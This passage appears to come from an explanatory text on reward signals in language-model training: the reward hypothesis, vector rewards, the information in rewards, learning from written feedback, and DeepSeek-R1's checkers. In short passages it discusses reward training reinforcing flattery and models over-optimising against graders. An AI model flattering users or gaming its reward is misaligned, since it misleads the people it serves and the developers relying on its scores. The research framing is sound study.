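The same problem arises across responses. Standard RLHF scores each response separately, so the rewards from different conversations add up just as the rewards from the two chapters did. Suppose two people ask the same difficult question in different words, and a developer finds either of two answers acceptable but wants both people to get the same one. No score for individual responses can express this preference without favouring one of the answers. The developer has to pick an answer or build a reward that depends on both conversations.

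### When one number is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of someone's preferences for the hypothesis to hold. They start with preferences between histories, meaning sequences of events, and between gambles on which history will happen. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent these preferences if, and only if, they satisfy five conditions:

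- *Completeness*: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
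- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same event to the start of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but never reverses which is better.

The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Together they guarantee a utility function u, which gives each history a number so that better gambles have higher expected utility. It is then easy to define a reward. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, the reward for t is the utility it adds:

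```
r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)
```

Adding up these rewards gives the utility of the complete history. But someone has to remember all of h to calculate them, and Bowling and colleagues point out that this may be impossible for any agent or observer with limited memory. Temporal γ-indifference removes the need. When it holds as well, utility takes the form

```
u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)
```

where h is now what follows step t, and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The reward r(t) depends on the current step alone.

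The publisher's goal breaks only this last condition. British spelling in chapter 2 is better than American if chapter 1 used British spelling, but worse if chapter 1 used American, so the earlier step reverses the preference. The goal satisfies the other four conditions, so a single number can express it as long as the number also depends on earlier steps. Much of the argument about scalar reward is about whether the reward can depend on the past in this way.

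The other conditions are harder to repair, and some familiar moral attitudes conflict with them. A person who would not accept even the smallest risk of killing a child for any gain in convenience violates continuity. Rules that limit average risk can violate independence, because a plan that breaks the limit on its own may comply when mixed with a cautious plan, and then beat an alternative it lost to before.

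Completeness raises the deepest problem. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable. Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs should take whichever one adds £10 to the salary. Someone choosing between life as a nurse in her home town and life as a musician abroad may find that an extra £10 does not help her decide, which suggests that the two were never equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that if the reward hypothesis is true, a reward can encode only goals that rule out incomparable values and values with no common measure.

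A defender can answer that these attitudes are mistakes. People do accept small risks to children for convenience whenever they drive to the shops, and the nurse-musician will eventually have to choose. Bowling and colleagues also note that irrational behaviour doesn't refute the hypothesis, because how someone states a goal is separate from how well they pursue it. But philosophers disagree about whether rational values must all be comparable. Using a reward model means taking a side, because the model gives every reply a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

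### Several numbers instead of one

Some critics of the claim that reward is enough would replace the single number with a vector, which is a list of numbers with one for each objective. Part of their case is that adding objectives together can rule out good compromises. Suppose a friend has written a bad novel and asks for an opinion. Three possible replies score as follows for honesty and kindness:

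| Reply | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 0 |
| Flattering | 0 | 10 |
| Tactful | 4 | 4 |

If honesty has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, the blunt reply scores 10w, the flattering one 10(1 − w), and the tactful one 4. For any w, at least one of the blunt and flattering replies scores 5 or more. So no choice of weights gives the tactful reply the highest score, even though most people would probably want to give it.

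This is a good argument against weighted sums, but it doesn't show that a single number is not enough. A developer could score each reply by whichever of its two qualities is weaker, giving 0, 0 and 4. The tactful reply then gets the highest score, which is still a single number. The problem recurs when a goal covers several steps or several conversations, because reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all of them.

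In such cases a vector can do more than a single Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some vector of Markov rewards can pick out that set. The publisher's goal needs only two rewards. The first is +1 for British spelling in chapter 1 and −1 for British spelling in chapter 2, the second is the reverse, and neither total may fall below zero. Matching policies get zero on both totals, while mismatched ones fail because they get +1 on one and −1 on the other. The program needs no memory of its earlier choice, but someone has to check two totals at the end, and ordinary reinforcement learning only maximises one. According to Bowling and colleagues, gaining this extra power always means violating at least one of their five conditions.

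The practical case for vectors is stronger. Suppose developers train a self-driving car on a reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel, and then the price of fuel doubles. The reward now gives fuel the wrong weight, so they have to retrain the car on a new one. If the car had learned about each objective separately, it could switch to a different balance straight away. Separate numbers also help people find out what went wrong in an accident, because they show what the car gave up and what it got in return.

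Supporters of vectors also appeal to biology. Animals seem to have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company that work on different timescales, since pain needs attention at once and hunger can wait. But evolution produced all of these drives by selecting for one thing, reproductive success. Someone who thinks that reward is enough can therefore cite the same evidence to argue that a single outer reward might lead a learner to develop many inner ones. The critics accept that this could happen, but they think it is easier and safer to write the objectives down separately than to hope that a learner will discover them.

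When a reward is a vector, with separate scores for qualities such as kindness and honesty, someone still has to decide how much kindness is worth a small lie, but other people can find that decision and change it. In RLHF, raters make the decision privately each time they pick one reply over another.

### How many bits a reward carries

Even when a number can express a goal, it may tell the learner very little. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, then finding out whether it succeeded provides on average

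```
H(p) = − p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)   bits
```

A learner gains almost no information from a result that is nearly certain in advance. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, it gets an average of 0.08 bits from each result, because nearly every attempt fails.

| Feedback on one attempt | Information |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, when half of attempts succeed | 1 bit |
| Pass or fail, when 10% succeed | 0.47 bits |
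| Pass or fail, when 1% succeed | 0.08 bits |
| Pass or fail, when all or none succeed | 0 bits |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | at most 2.8 bits |
| Model answer of 1,000 tokens | about 1,000 bits |

The last figure relies on an estimate in *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. The article puts the usual loss of language models at around 0.69 nats, or one bit, per token. A model would need that much information to memorise the answer word for word, so the estimate overstates how much useful information the answer contains.

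A reward model's scores can have many decimal places, but the extra digits don't add information about the raters. A model trained on 100,000 comparisons receives at most 100,000 bits of information about their preferences. Everything else in its scores comes from what it learned before that training.

Schulman and colleagues also explain why, in policy gradient methods such as group relative policy optimisation, a long attempt gives the learner no more information than a short one. For each attempt, these methods calculate the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that attempt more probable. They multiply this direction by the advantage, a number that measures how much better the attempt scored than the average. The model wrote the attempt itself, so the direction contains no information about what the grader rewards. All of that information is in the advantage. If the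 advantage can take only two values, it provides at most one bit, whether the attempt is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

They estimate on this basis that training on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, provided at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that was trained without supervised fine-tuning, made about 5.3 million attempts. If each provided one bit, the total information from the reward would be about 670 kilobytes, less than many phone photographs.

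To test whether reinforcement learning needs so little capacity, Thinking Machines used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest standard add-on has about 3 million trainable parameters. Reinforcement learning on maths problems worked as well with this add-on as it did when all the weights were trained. In supervised fine-tuning, small add-ons fell behind once the training data exceeded their capacity. These results fit the estimate well, although they measure how much capacity the learner needed, not how many bits it received.

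The limit of one bit per attempt applies to policy gradients and may not apply to reinforcement learning in general. An agent that also learns to predict what it will see next could get much more information from each attempt. One bit is only an upper limit, and a model that never succeeds gets no information.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning has produced some of the largest recent gains in mathematics and programming, although by this count it should be a weak way to train a language model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, show how little a model may need to store to improve. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, and trained only a handful of extra numbers. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers through the network. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K maths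 word problems the model then solved.

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Training consisted of three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, for a total of 90,000 attempts and at most 90,000 bits of feedback. Everything the model learned from those attempts had to fit in thirteen numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

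The size of the gain is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, which would make the improvement from training 13 numbers less than four points. The paper also lists 76.0 as the score of a smaller model from the same family. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six sets of maths problems, the average rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 when only 13 numbers were trained, and to 55.2 when all 7.6 billion parameters could change. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the full gain.

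Morris and colleagues explain the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in terms of signal and noise. A written solution contains the steps that matter, but also the writer's phrasing, layout and choice of which step to mention first. Supervised fine-tuning cannot distinguish these, so the model uses its limited capacity to learn all of them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem. If it opens with "Let's see" as often when it fails as when it succeeds, the effects on that phrase tend to cancel out. A habit that makes success more likely, such as checking the arithmetic, is reinforced repeatedly. The reward provides few bits, but nearly all of them concern whether the model solved the problem.

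Individual updates are still noisy, because a successful attempt gets credit for everything in it, and only averaging over many attempts removes the credit given to incidental details. But a signal with a thousand times more bits isn't necessarily a thousand times better. Most of the bits in an example answer are about predicting the next word, which matters little to a developer who wants correct answers.

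A few bits can also be enough when the learner only has to choose between things it can already do. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one book in a library of a million, but writing a new book takes far more information. If a pretrained model already solves a kind of problem in several ways, some more reliable than others, training needs only enough information to favour the reliable ones. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and need only change its style, perhaps by writing out longer solutions.

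The shortage of bits is a serious problem when the learner starts with nothing. Programs that learned Atari games from scratch, using only the score, needed far more practice than a person, who already knows what a ball and a wall are. Teaching a model English by rewarding good essays would be impractical if it began by producing random characters, because it would almost never write one. For the same reason, developers often train a model on worked examples of a new kind of task before they start rewarding it. The examples raise its success rate enough that a pass or fail provides useful information.

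Experiments on combining the two methods support this picture. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with distillation (fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers). On the same maths questions, reinforcement learning did better in almost all cases, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. They note that earlier studies disagree about which method is better alone, so the advantage of combining them may hold up better than the advantage of reinforcement learning over distillation.

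All of this evidence comes from mathematics, and much of it from one family of models. Llama models improved less than Qwen models when Morris and colleagues trained very few parameters, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, some of the apparent improvement in reasoning from training 26 bytes of parameters may instead be improved recall of pretraining material.

### When the target is in doubt

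The argument for training on a few well-chosen bits of feedback assumes that the reward matches what the developer wants. This is a fair assumption for arithmetic, where the developer wants the correct answer. It is much less safe for values and manners, where the reward stands in for a judgment that nobody has fully stated.

The amount of information in the reward may not be the main obstacle. A pretrained model was trained on an enormous amount of kind and tactful advice, so it probably doesn't need many bits to start giving some. But it was also trained on a great deal of flattery, which it can produce just as easily. If raters tend to prefer replies that take their side, the reward will reinforce flattery as efficiently as it reinforces correct sums. Since 26 bytes can noticeably change how a model does mathematics, a small but consistent error in the reward may also be able to change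 how it treats people.

The target is even less certain when values are incomparable. Suppose someone asks whether to report an elderly colleague's mistake. One reply puts fairness to the customers first, and the other puts mercy first. A rater who believes that neither reply is better, and that they are not equal either, still has to pick one. Her reluctant choice usually counts as much as a confident one, and training raises the probability of whatever the chosen reply happened to contain.

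A click also doesn't show why the rater preferred a reply. Suppose a user missed her sister's engagement party, and the rater prefers a reply that is warm, is longer than the other, includes a draft apology, and assures the user that her sister is overreacting. Any of these features might be the reason. If 20 such features could each matter or not, there are about a million possible explanations, and in principle 20 perfectly chosen comparisons could find the right one. In practice, the features tend to occur together. If every warm reply in the training data also takes the user's side, no number of clicks can show whether raters wanted warmth or agreement, because both explanations predict the same clicks. A rater could settle it in one sentence by writing that she liked the warm tone but that the reply shouldn't have blamed the sister.

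## Training on feedback given in words

Suppose one rater gives the reply about the engagement party 3 out of 10. Another writes, "That was dismissive. She feels guilty, and you told her to get over it." The second rater identified the fault, pointed to the evidence and implied a remedy. Developers still have to decide how to use her comment in training, because it is neither a score to maximize nor a text to imitate.

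*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) offers a way to compare comments with other kinds of feedback. It models feedback as a choice from a set of options, with a rule that links the choice to behaviour. In a comparison, the rater chooses between two attempts. In a demonstration, the options are everything the learner could have done. A correction is a choice among possible changes, and adding the chosen change to the original attempt gives the improved one. A description attaches a value to a feature, so it applies wherever that feature appears.

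The comment about the dismissive reply corrects that reply and also describes a fault shared by any other reply that brushes guilt aside. No simple formula can identify those other replies, but a language model has already learned a good deal about what "dismissive" means. Methods that train on feedback given in words try to use that knowledge.

### Imitating revised answers

One early method uses the comment to produce a better answer, then trains the model to copy that answer. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, tested it on short Python programs, building on work that Scheurer and others had published in 2022. It has four steps:

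1. The model writes a program that fails its tests.
2. A person explains what is wrong and how to fix it.
3. A second model rewrites the program using the explanation.
4. The developers fine-tune the original model on rewrites that pass the tests.

In one example, a program should have summed every other number in a list but summed all of them. The annotator pointed this out and suggested moving through the list in steps of two, and the second model made the change.

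The original model, the 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono, failed all 30 attempts at 321 of 974 beginners' tasks. Annotators wrote a comment and a repaired program for the failures. Each pair took 27 minutes on average and cost about $23. The researchers used 44 of these examples to train the rewriting model. Given human comments on 128 other tasks, it repaired 78 programs (61 per cent), which the researchers used for the final fine-tuning.

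| Programs used for fine-tuning | Attempts that passed on 100 test tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% |
| Repairs that people wrote | 33% |
| Repairs that a model wrote from human comments | 36% |
| Repairs that InstructGPT wrote from its own comments | 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt |

The rewriting depended on the content of the comments. Before any special training, CodeGen-Mono repaired 13.8 per cent of the failures within ten attempts when given the right comment, and 4.0 per cent when given a comment about another program.

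However, the comments may not explain all of the improvement. The benchmark's own solutions were also correct, yet training on them didn't help. Chen and colleagues suggest that the repaired programs were closer to the model's usual output, so training had less to change. With only 100 test tasks, the difference between 33 and 36 per cent is too small to show that comments are better than repairs by hand.

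They also applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using up to 5,000 human comments. No program can test whether a summary is good, so another language model rated five rewrites of each summary and the researchers kept the best. The summaries improved as the number of comments grew. When the researchers also used human comparisons to choose among the trained model's summaries, the chosen summaries were about as good as those written by people.

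The final stage is supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten replies without the comments, so nothing in the data shows what a comment changed. If the rewritten reply about the sister is kinder and also twice as long, the model learns to copy both.

### Learning which responses draw which comments

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep the comment on each response in the training data. They put it before the request and train the model to reproduce the response that received it. Bad responses are useful too, because they teach the model what "dismissive" or "muddled" means. Afterwards, the user or developer puts a favourable comment before a new request, and the model writes the kind of response that tends to receive such a comment. Luo and colleagues call this a feedback-conditional policy.

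If c is the comment, the policy that this training aims for is

```
π(y | x, c) = π₀(y | x) · p(c | x, y) / Z(x, c)
```

where p(c | x, y) is the chance that a reviewer would make comment c about response y, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule. Take the starting model that advises a written apology 60 per cent of the time, a phone call 30 per cent and waiting 10 per cent. Suppose a reviewer would write "kind and practical" about 20 per cent of the apologies, 60 per cent of the calls and 10 per cent of the replies that advise waiting. With that comment in front of the request, the model should suggest an apology 39 per cent of the time, a call 58 and waiting 3. With "dismissive" in front, it should suggest waiting much more often.

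The training uses the ordinary loss for predicting text, so the researchers don't need to calculate p(c | x, y). After an initial round of training on existing responses, they prompt the model with favourable comments to get new responses, collect a new comment on each one, and train on the new pairs. If the model gives a muddled response to "clear and correct", the reviewer describes it as muddled, and the model learns to associate the response with that comment instead.

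The researchers tested this on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, mainly in mathematics. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, acted as the reviewer and also scored each response. The researchers used those scores to train a comparison model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). With written feedback, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 27.0 per cent to 28.8 after the first round and 38.7 after the second. The model trained on scores did about as well, reaching 38.4, though maths is a subject where scores should work best.

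The model had clearly learned what the comments meant. On one benchmark, it solved 68.5 per cent of problems after a favourable comment but only 17.1 per cent after one that described the answer as incoherent and incomplete. When the comment mentioned unnecessary code, 74 per cent of the responses contained code.

Feedback in words also made training unstable. When comments praised conciseness, the model wrote shorter responses, received more praise for brevity, and shortened them again. The instability lasted until the researchers removed comments about length. This closely resembles over-optimisation, although the model was not maximising a score.

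The same comments can do harm if developers use them differently. Critique fine-tuning trains a model to write the comment when given the response. When Luo and colleagues tried this with their GPT-5-nano comments, maths accuracy fell to 9.1 per cent, which they attribute to the comments being too coarse for that method.

The title's promise of learning without scalar rewards is only partly true. The researchers used correctness to select problems on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and they used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as favourable. There is also a closer connection, which they derive themselves. The formula above is the exact solution to the RLHF objective when λ = 1 and the reward is

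```
r(x, y) = log p(c | x, y)
```

So for any one comment, some scalar reward would lead to the same policy. But with comments, nobody has to work out this reward, and a user can switch to a different one by typing a different comment.

### Using comments as hints during training

A third method gives the model a comment to help it write a better second draft, then trains it to do as well without the comment. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train DITTO, a model built to imitate people. Developers use such models in place of pupils, patients and customers when testing other systems. To imitate a pupil convincingly, a model has to make a pupil's mistakes, so the usual rewards for correct answers don't apply.

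For each request, the model being trained writes a draft, and a judging model scores it and comments on it. The first model writes a second draft after reading the comments, and the judge scores that too. All the drafts for the request form one GRPO group, and each draft's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

If two first drafts score 3 and 4, and the second drafts score 6 and 7, the average is 5 and the advantages are about −1.3, −0.6, +0.6 and +1.3. Training makes the model more likely to produce the second drafts from the original request alone, even though it needed the comments to write them. A separate part of the loss compares the second drafts with each other, so that the model also gets better at using comments.

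In one exercise, the model played a seller who needed at least $17.30 from a buyer called Samuel, who had offered $14 and then $16. Early in training, the judge gave the seller −1 for the relationship and singled out lines such as "Don't waste my time again", which the score alone wouldn't have identified. By step 100 the seller was politer but kept proposing elaborate bonus schemes that Samuel had already refused, and the judge's comments now focused on those.

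Sun and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on ten tasks, each scored up to 1. Its average score was 0.533 before training, 0.678 after ordinary GRPO with scores, and 0.726 after DITTO. Comments therefore helped, but training on scores alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement.

DITTO's largest gains over GRPO were 14 points for choosing the reply that best fits a particular user's style, and 11 points each for tracking false beliefs and predicting what characters in novels would decide. These tasks all have a fixed answer, so a judge's taste can't explain the gains. DITTO did slightly worse than GRPO at literary role play and at predicting pupils' wrong answers. Each task had only about 100 test items, so differences of two or three points mean little. DITTO also writes a second draft for every first one, and some of its advantage may come from the extra practice.

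The comparison on secrets is harder to interpret. In the negotiation exercises, models trained with ordinary GRPO became worse at keeping information private, while those trained with DITTO preserved this ability better. Sun and colleagues say that the scalar reward did not directly target secret-keeping, though the comments could address it. DITTO's advantage may therefore come from mentioning secrets at all, and a developer might get some of the same benefit by including secret-keeping in the score.

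### Teaching a grader to give reasons

Developers can also train the reward model on feedback given in words. A generative reward model writes a critique of two responses before it picks one, and developers commonly train it by checking only the pick. With only two options, the model can easily pick correctly for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example with two answers about the French Revolution. The model chose the same answer as the human reviewer, but for its better structure, and stated that both answers were factually correct. The reviewer had rejected the other answer because it contained historical errors.

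They found flawed critiques behind 26 per cent of correct picks by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44 per cent by a specialised 7-billion-parameter model. A critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one. This may be somewhat unfair, since two people can reject an essay for different good reasons.

To train a better reward model, Wang and colleagues compare its critique with a human reviewer's. Another language model extracts the main points from both and measures their overlap with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that match and the share of the reviewer's points that it found. Suppose the reviewer makes two points and the model makes three. If one matches, F1 is 0.4, and if two match, it is 0.8. The reward is then

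```
wrong pick:                       0
right pick, F1 of 0.5 or less:    1
right pick, F1 above 0.5:         1 + λ
```

where λ is the size of the bonus, not the price of moving away from the starting model. A carefully written human critique thus becomes a single yes or no. But the answer concerns the model's reasons, which a reward for the pick alone leaves out.

Few datasets include written critiques, so they trained a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for examples without critiques. They kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed. Simply mixing examples that could earn the bonus with examples that couldn't did worse than using no bonus.

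Training with the bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 64.8 per cent. The researchers also trained a language model with each version. Four judging models rated the responses from the model trained with the critique-based reward better in 52 per cent of comparisons and the other model's better in 39 per cent. The rest were ties.

However, reward models that output only a number did better at this size:

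| Reward model | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar (three models) | 8 billion | 66%, 68% and 69% |
| Wang and colleagues' | 7 billion | 65% |
| Scalar (one model) | 70 billion | 72% |
| Wang and colleagues' | 32 billion | 73% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that generative reward models benefit more from size than scalar ones do. The figures fit this, but they include only one large scalar model, and different developers trained the scalar models on different data. Much of the benefit of size was also present before Wang and colleagues trained their models on critiques. At that point, the 32-billion-parameter model already scored 67 per cent and the smaller one 52.

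### Making an expert's time go further

Written feedback may be most valuable when few people can judge the work. A good editor can assess a short story, but not the 100,000 stories a model might write during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested whether a weaker grader could learn an expert's standards from fewer critiques.

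The "expert" was a stronger language model, not a person. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued each one and scored it out of 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both experiments, the day-to-day grader was another copy of the weaker model.

To find the best achievable result, they first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured how much of this gain each cheaper method recovered:

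```
gap recovered = (final score − initial score) / (best score − initial score)
```

The expert's scores count here, whatever the weaker grader thinks.

The methods that need fewer expert judgments work in rounds. The model trains on the weaker grader's scores for a while, the expert critiques some of the model's latest work, and the grader learns from those critiques before the model's training resumes. Each round needs new critiques because the model's writing changes as it trains for higher scores, and it may develop faults that were absent from the grader's training data. The table also shows how many fewer expert judgments each method needed than direct training.

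| How the grader learned | Qwen3-8B (stories) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (research plans) |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in its prompt, based on the critiques | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on full critiques, smaller budgets | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on full critiques, largest budget | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

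The figures in the first row are generous because the researchers used the expert to detect over-optimisation and stop in time. Rubrics (written marking guides) helped Qwen but did no better than the plain grader for Haiku. In both experiments, nearly all the benefit came in the first round. After that, the models were satisfying the grader in ways that a new prompt could not easily correct.

Fine-tuning worked much better, but "20 times fewer" critiques still means thousands. The smallest number used with Qwen was 3,000 before training began and another 1,500 in each round. Fine-tuning on only a few critiques made the grader agree less with the expert than it had at the start.

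Ye and Benton also tested the critiques and scores separately. They trained one version of the Qwen grader to predict the expert's scores without critiques, using as much data as the largest budget allowed. Over-optimisation set in within 200 steps in every round. They gave another version the expert's critique but not the score, had it write its own assessment, and then trained it to produce that assessment without the critique. This recovered about 80 per cent of the gap, the same as training on critiques and scores together with a matching budget.

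This is the best evidence in these studies that a grader can learn something from words that it doesn't learn from scores. But the scores-only grader produced a number straight away, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, which may have made them harder to fool even without the expert's critiques. Wang and colleagues' comparison better isolates the effect of human critiques, since both of their reward models wrote critiques and only one received a bonus for matching the human's. The difference was three percentage points of accuracy, which is useful but much less dramatic.

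Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they tested the scores-only grader only on stories. Using a model as the expert also makes the problem easier. Opus applied one prompt's standards to every story, and when it graded the same work again, its scores typically varied by four or five points. A group of human editors would probably disagree more, and they would tire long before writing three thousand critiques.

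### Learning to take correction from a pass or fail

In all these methods, the words help to change the model's weights. A model can also use a comment during a conversation just by reading it, without changing its weights. Some models do this badly, repeating their mistake or guessing when they should ask. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained this skill with a single number for each conversation in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*. They took the idea of social meta-learning from research on how children learn to learn from other people.

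A student model tries to solve a maths problem. If it gets the answer wrong, a teacher model that knows the solution gives it guidance, and the student tries again, for up to four turns. The conversation gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes the successful conversations more likely. The reward doesn't include the teacher's advice, but a student that ignores good advice will usually fail.

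The main student was Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, trained on 2,000 competition problems. The researchers tested it on easier maths problems, presented either in full or one piece at a time. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training | Complete problem | Problem in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 93.2 | 67.1 |
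| Reinforcement learning on conversations | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Training on single answers made the model better at maths but hardly improved its use of information that arrived later, while training on conversations improved both. Extra practice doesn't seem to explain this, because a model that made four times as many single attempts did about as well as the conversation-trained model on its first answer but fell further behind as the conversation went on. Training on maths conversations also helped the model use feedback on programming problems, and vice versa.

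The reward was less effective at teaching the student to ask questions. The student learned this strategy slowly, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on conversations to which they had added useful questions. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned student was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification when a problem was incomplete.

A scalar reward can therefore train a model to accept correction in words, at least where a program can check the final answer. For personal advice, developers would need another way to judge whether the conversation succeeded. The correction also lasts only for that conversation. If a user explains that a reply was dismissive, the model may do better in its next message, but its weights stay the same for the next user.

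### Where the words become a score again

Scores alone can be enough to train a model, even though they discard information that a comment would carry. People who favour training on words often start from this loss, and the count of bits per attempt suggests that it is real. But in Ye and Benton's experiment, the best achievable result came from training both models on the expert's scores, without critiques, so by definition this method recovered the whole gap. The critiques reduced the number of times the expert had to judge.

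Their cheaper methods also train the story-writing model on a score, although the grader learns from paragraphs of criticism. In DITTO, GRPO uses only the drafts' scores, and the comments affect training by improving some of the drafts. The feedback-conditional policy comes closest to training directly on words, but it only matched the model trained on scores.

Feedback in words seems most useful for deciding what the score should measure. One comment can show whether a rater wanted warmth or agreement, and the corrected score can then guide training on thousands of replies that the rater never reads. But a better-informed grader doesn't remove the limits on what scoring each conversation separately can express.

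Most of this evidence also concerns comments written by language models, which are cheap and tend to be long, orderly and consistent. Chen and colleagues found that human comments led to better programs than InstructGPT's comments did, even when InstructGPT supplied more of them. But InstructGPT was much weaker than today's models, and the researchers expected the difference to shrink. Human comments may also be less reliable than they look, because people can't always say why they prefer one reply to another and may offer whatever reason comes to mind.

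Written feedback also takes longer to give. Chen and colleagues' annotators needed nearly half an hour to explain and repair one short program. A rater could make dozens of comparisons in that time, and none of these experiments tested which would have taught the model more.

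## Checkers, AI judges and user clicks in place of human raters

Because paid raters can't keep up with a model in training, developers have looked for cheaper sources of judgment.

| Source | What it judges | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | A final answer or a piece of code | Usually 1 or 0 |
| AI judge | One or two replies, following written instructions | A score or a choice |
| User clicks | A reply to the user's own question | Thumbs up, thumbs down or nothing |

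User clicks do come from people, but nobody trains these people to judge, and they have a personal stake in the answer.

### Programs that check the answer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good test of how much a checker can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained it from a pretrained model using reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts. One was for accuracy, which a program checked, and the other was for format, which required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither part depended on how the model reasoned.

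The developers also let the model move far from where it started. They set λ, the weight of the penalty for moving away, to only 0.001. Every 400 steps they replaced the starting model in the penalty with the latest version, so earlier changes were no longer penalized.

On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school pupils, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent. Both scores after training are well above the average for human competitors. The model's responses grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it got no direct reward for either.

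R1-Zero used no human demonstrations in post-training, but its pretraining text included much mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

People also had to make the problems checkable. DeepSeek's collection included 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Several thousand contest problems had no public tests, so DeepSeek had a model write programs to generate tests. It then used correct submissions to throw out faulty tests and incorrect submissions to find tests that caught mistakes.

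The maths collection contains no proofs, because the developers found it too hard to tell whether a proof was correct. So even in mathematics, the checker covered only problems whose final answers a program can compare.

R1-Zero's scores date from January 2025, and newer models score much higher on competition mathematics. But the companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of those models' success comes from checkers and how much from human solutions, AI judges or better pretraining.

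### What DeepSeek added for human readers

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. This is unsurprising, since a correct answer earned the same reward in any mixture of languages. The model was also weak at writing and at answering general questions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model and trained it in four steps:

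1. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. Another model followed their examples to rewrite thousands more, people checked the results, and the developers fine-tuned on them.
2. Reinforcement learning with checkers followed, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output more readable.
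3. The developers fine-tuned the model again on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning used checkers for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (R1) |
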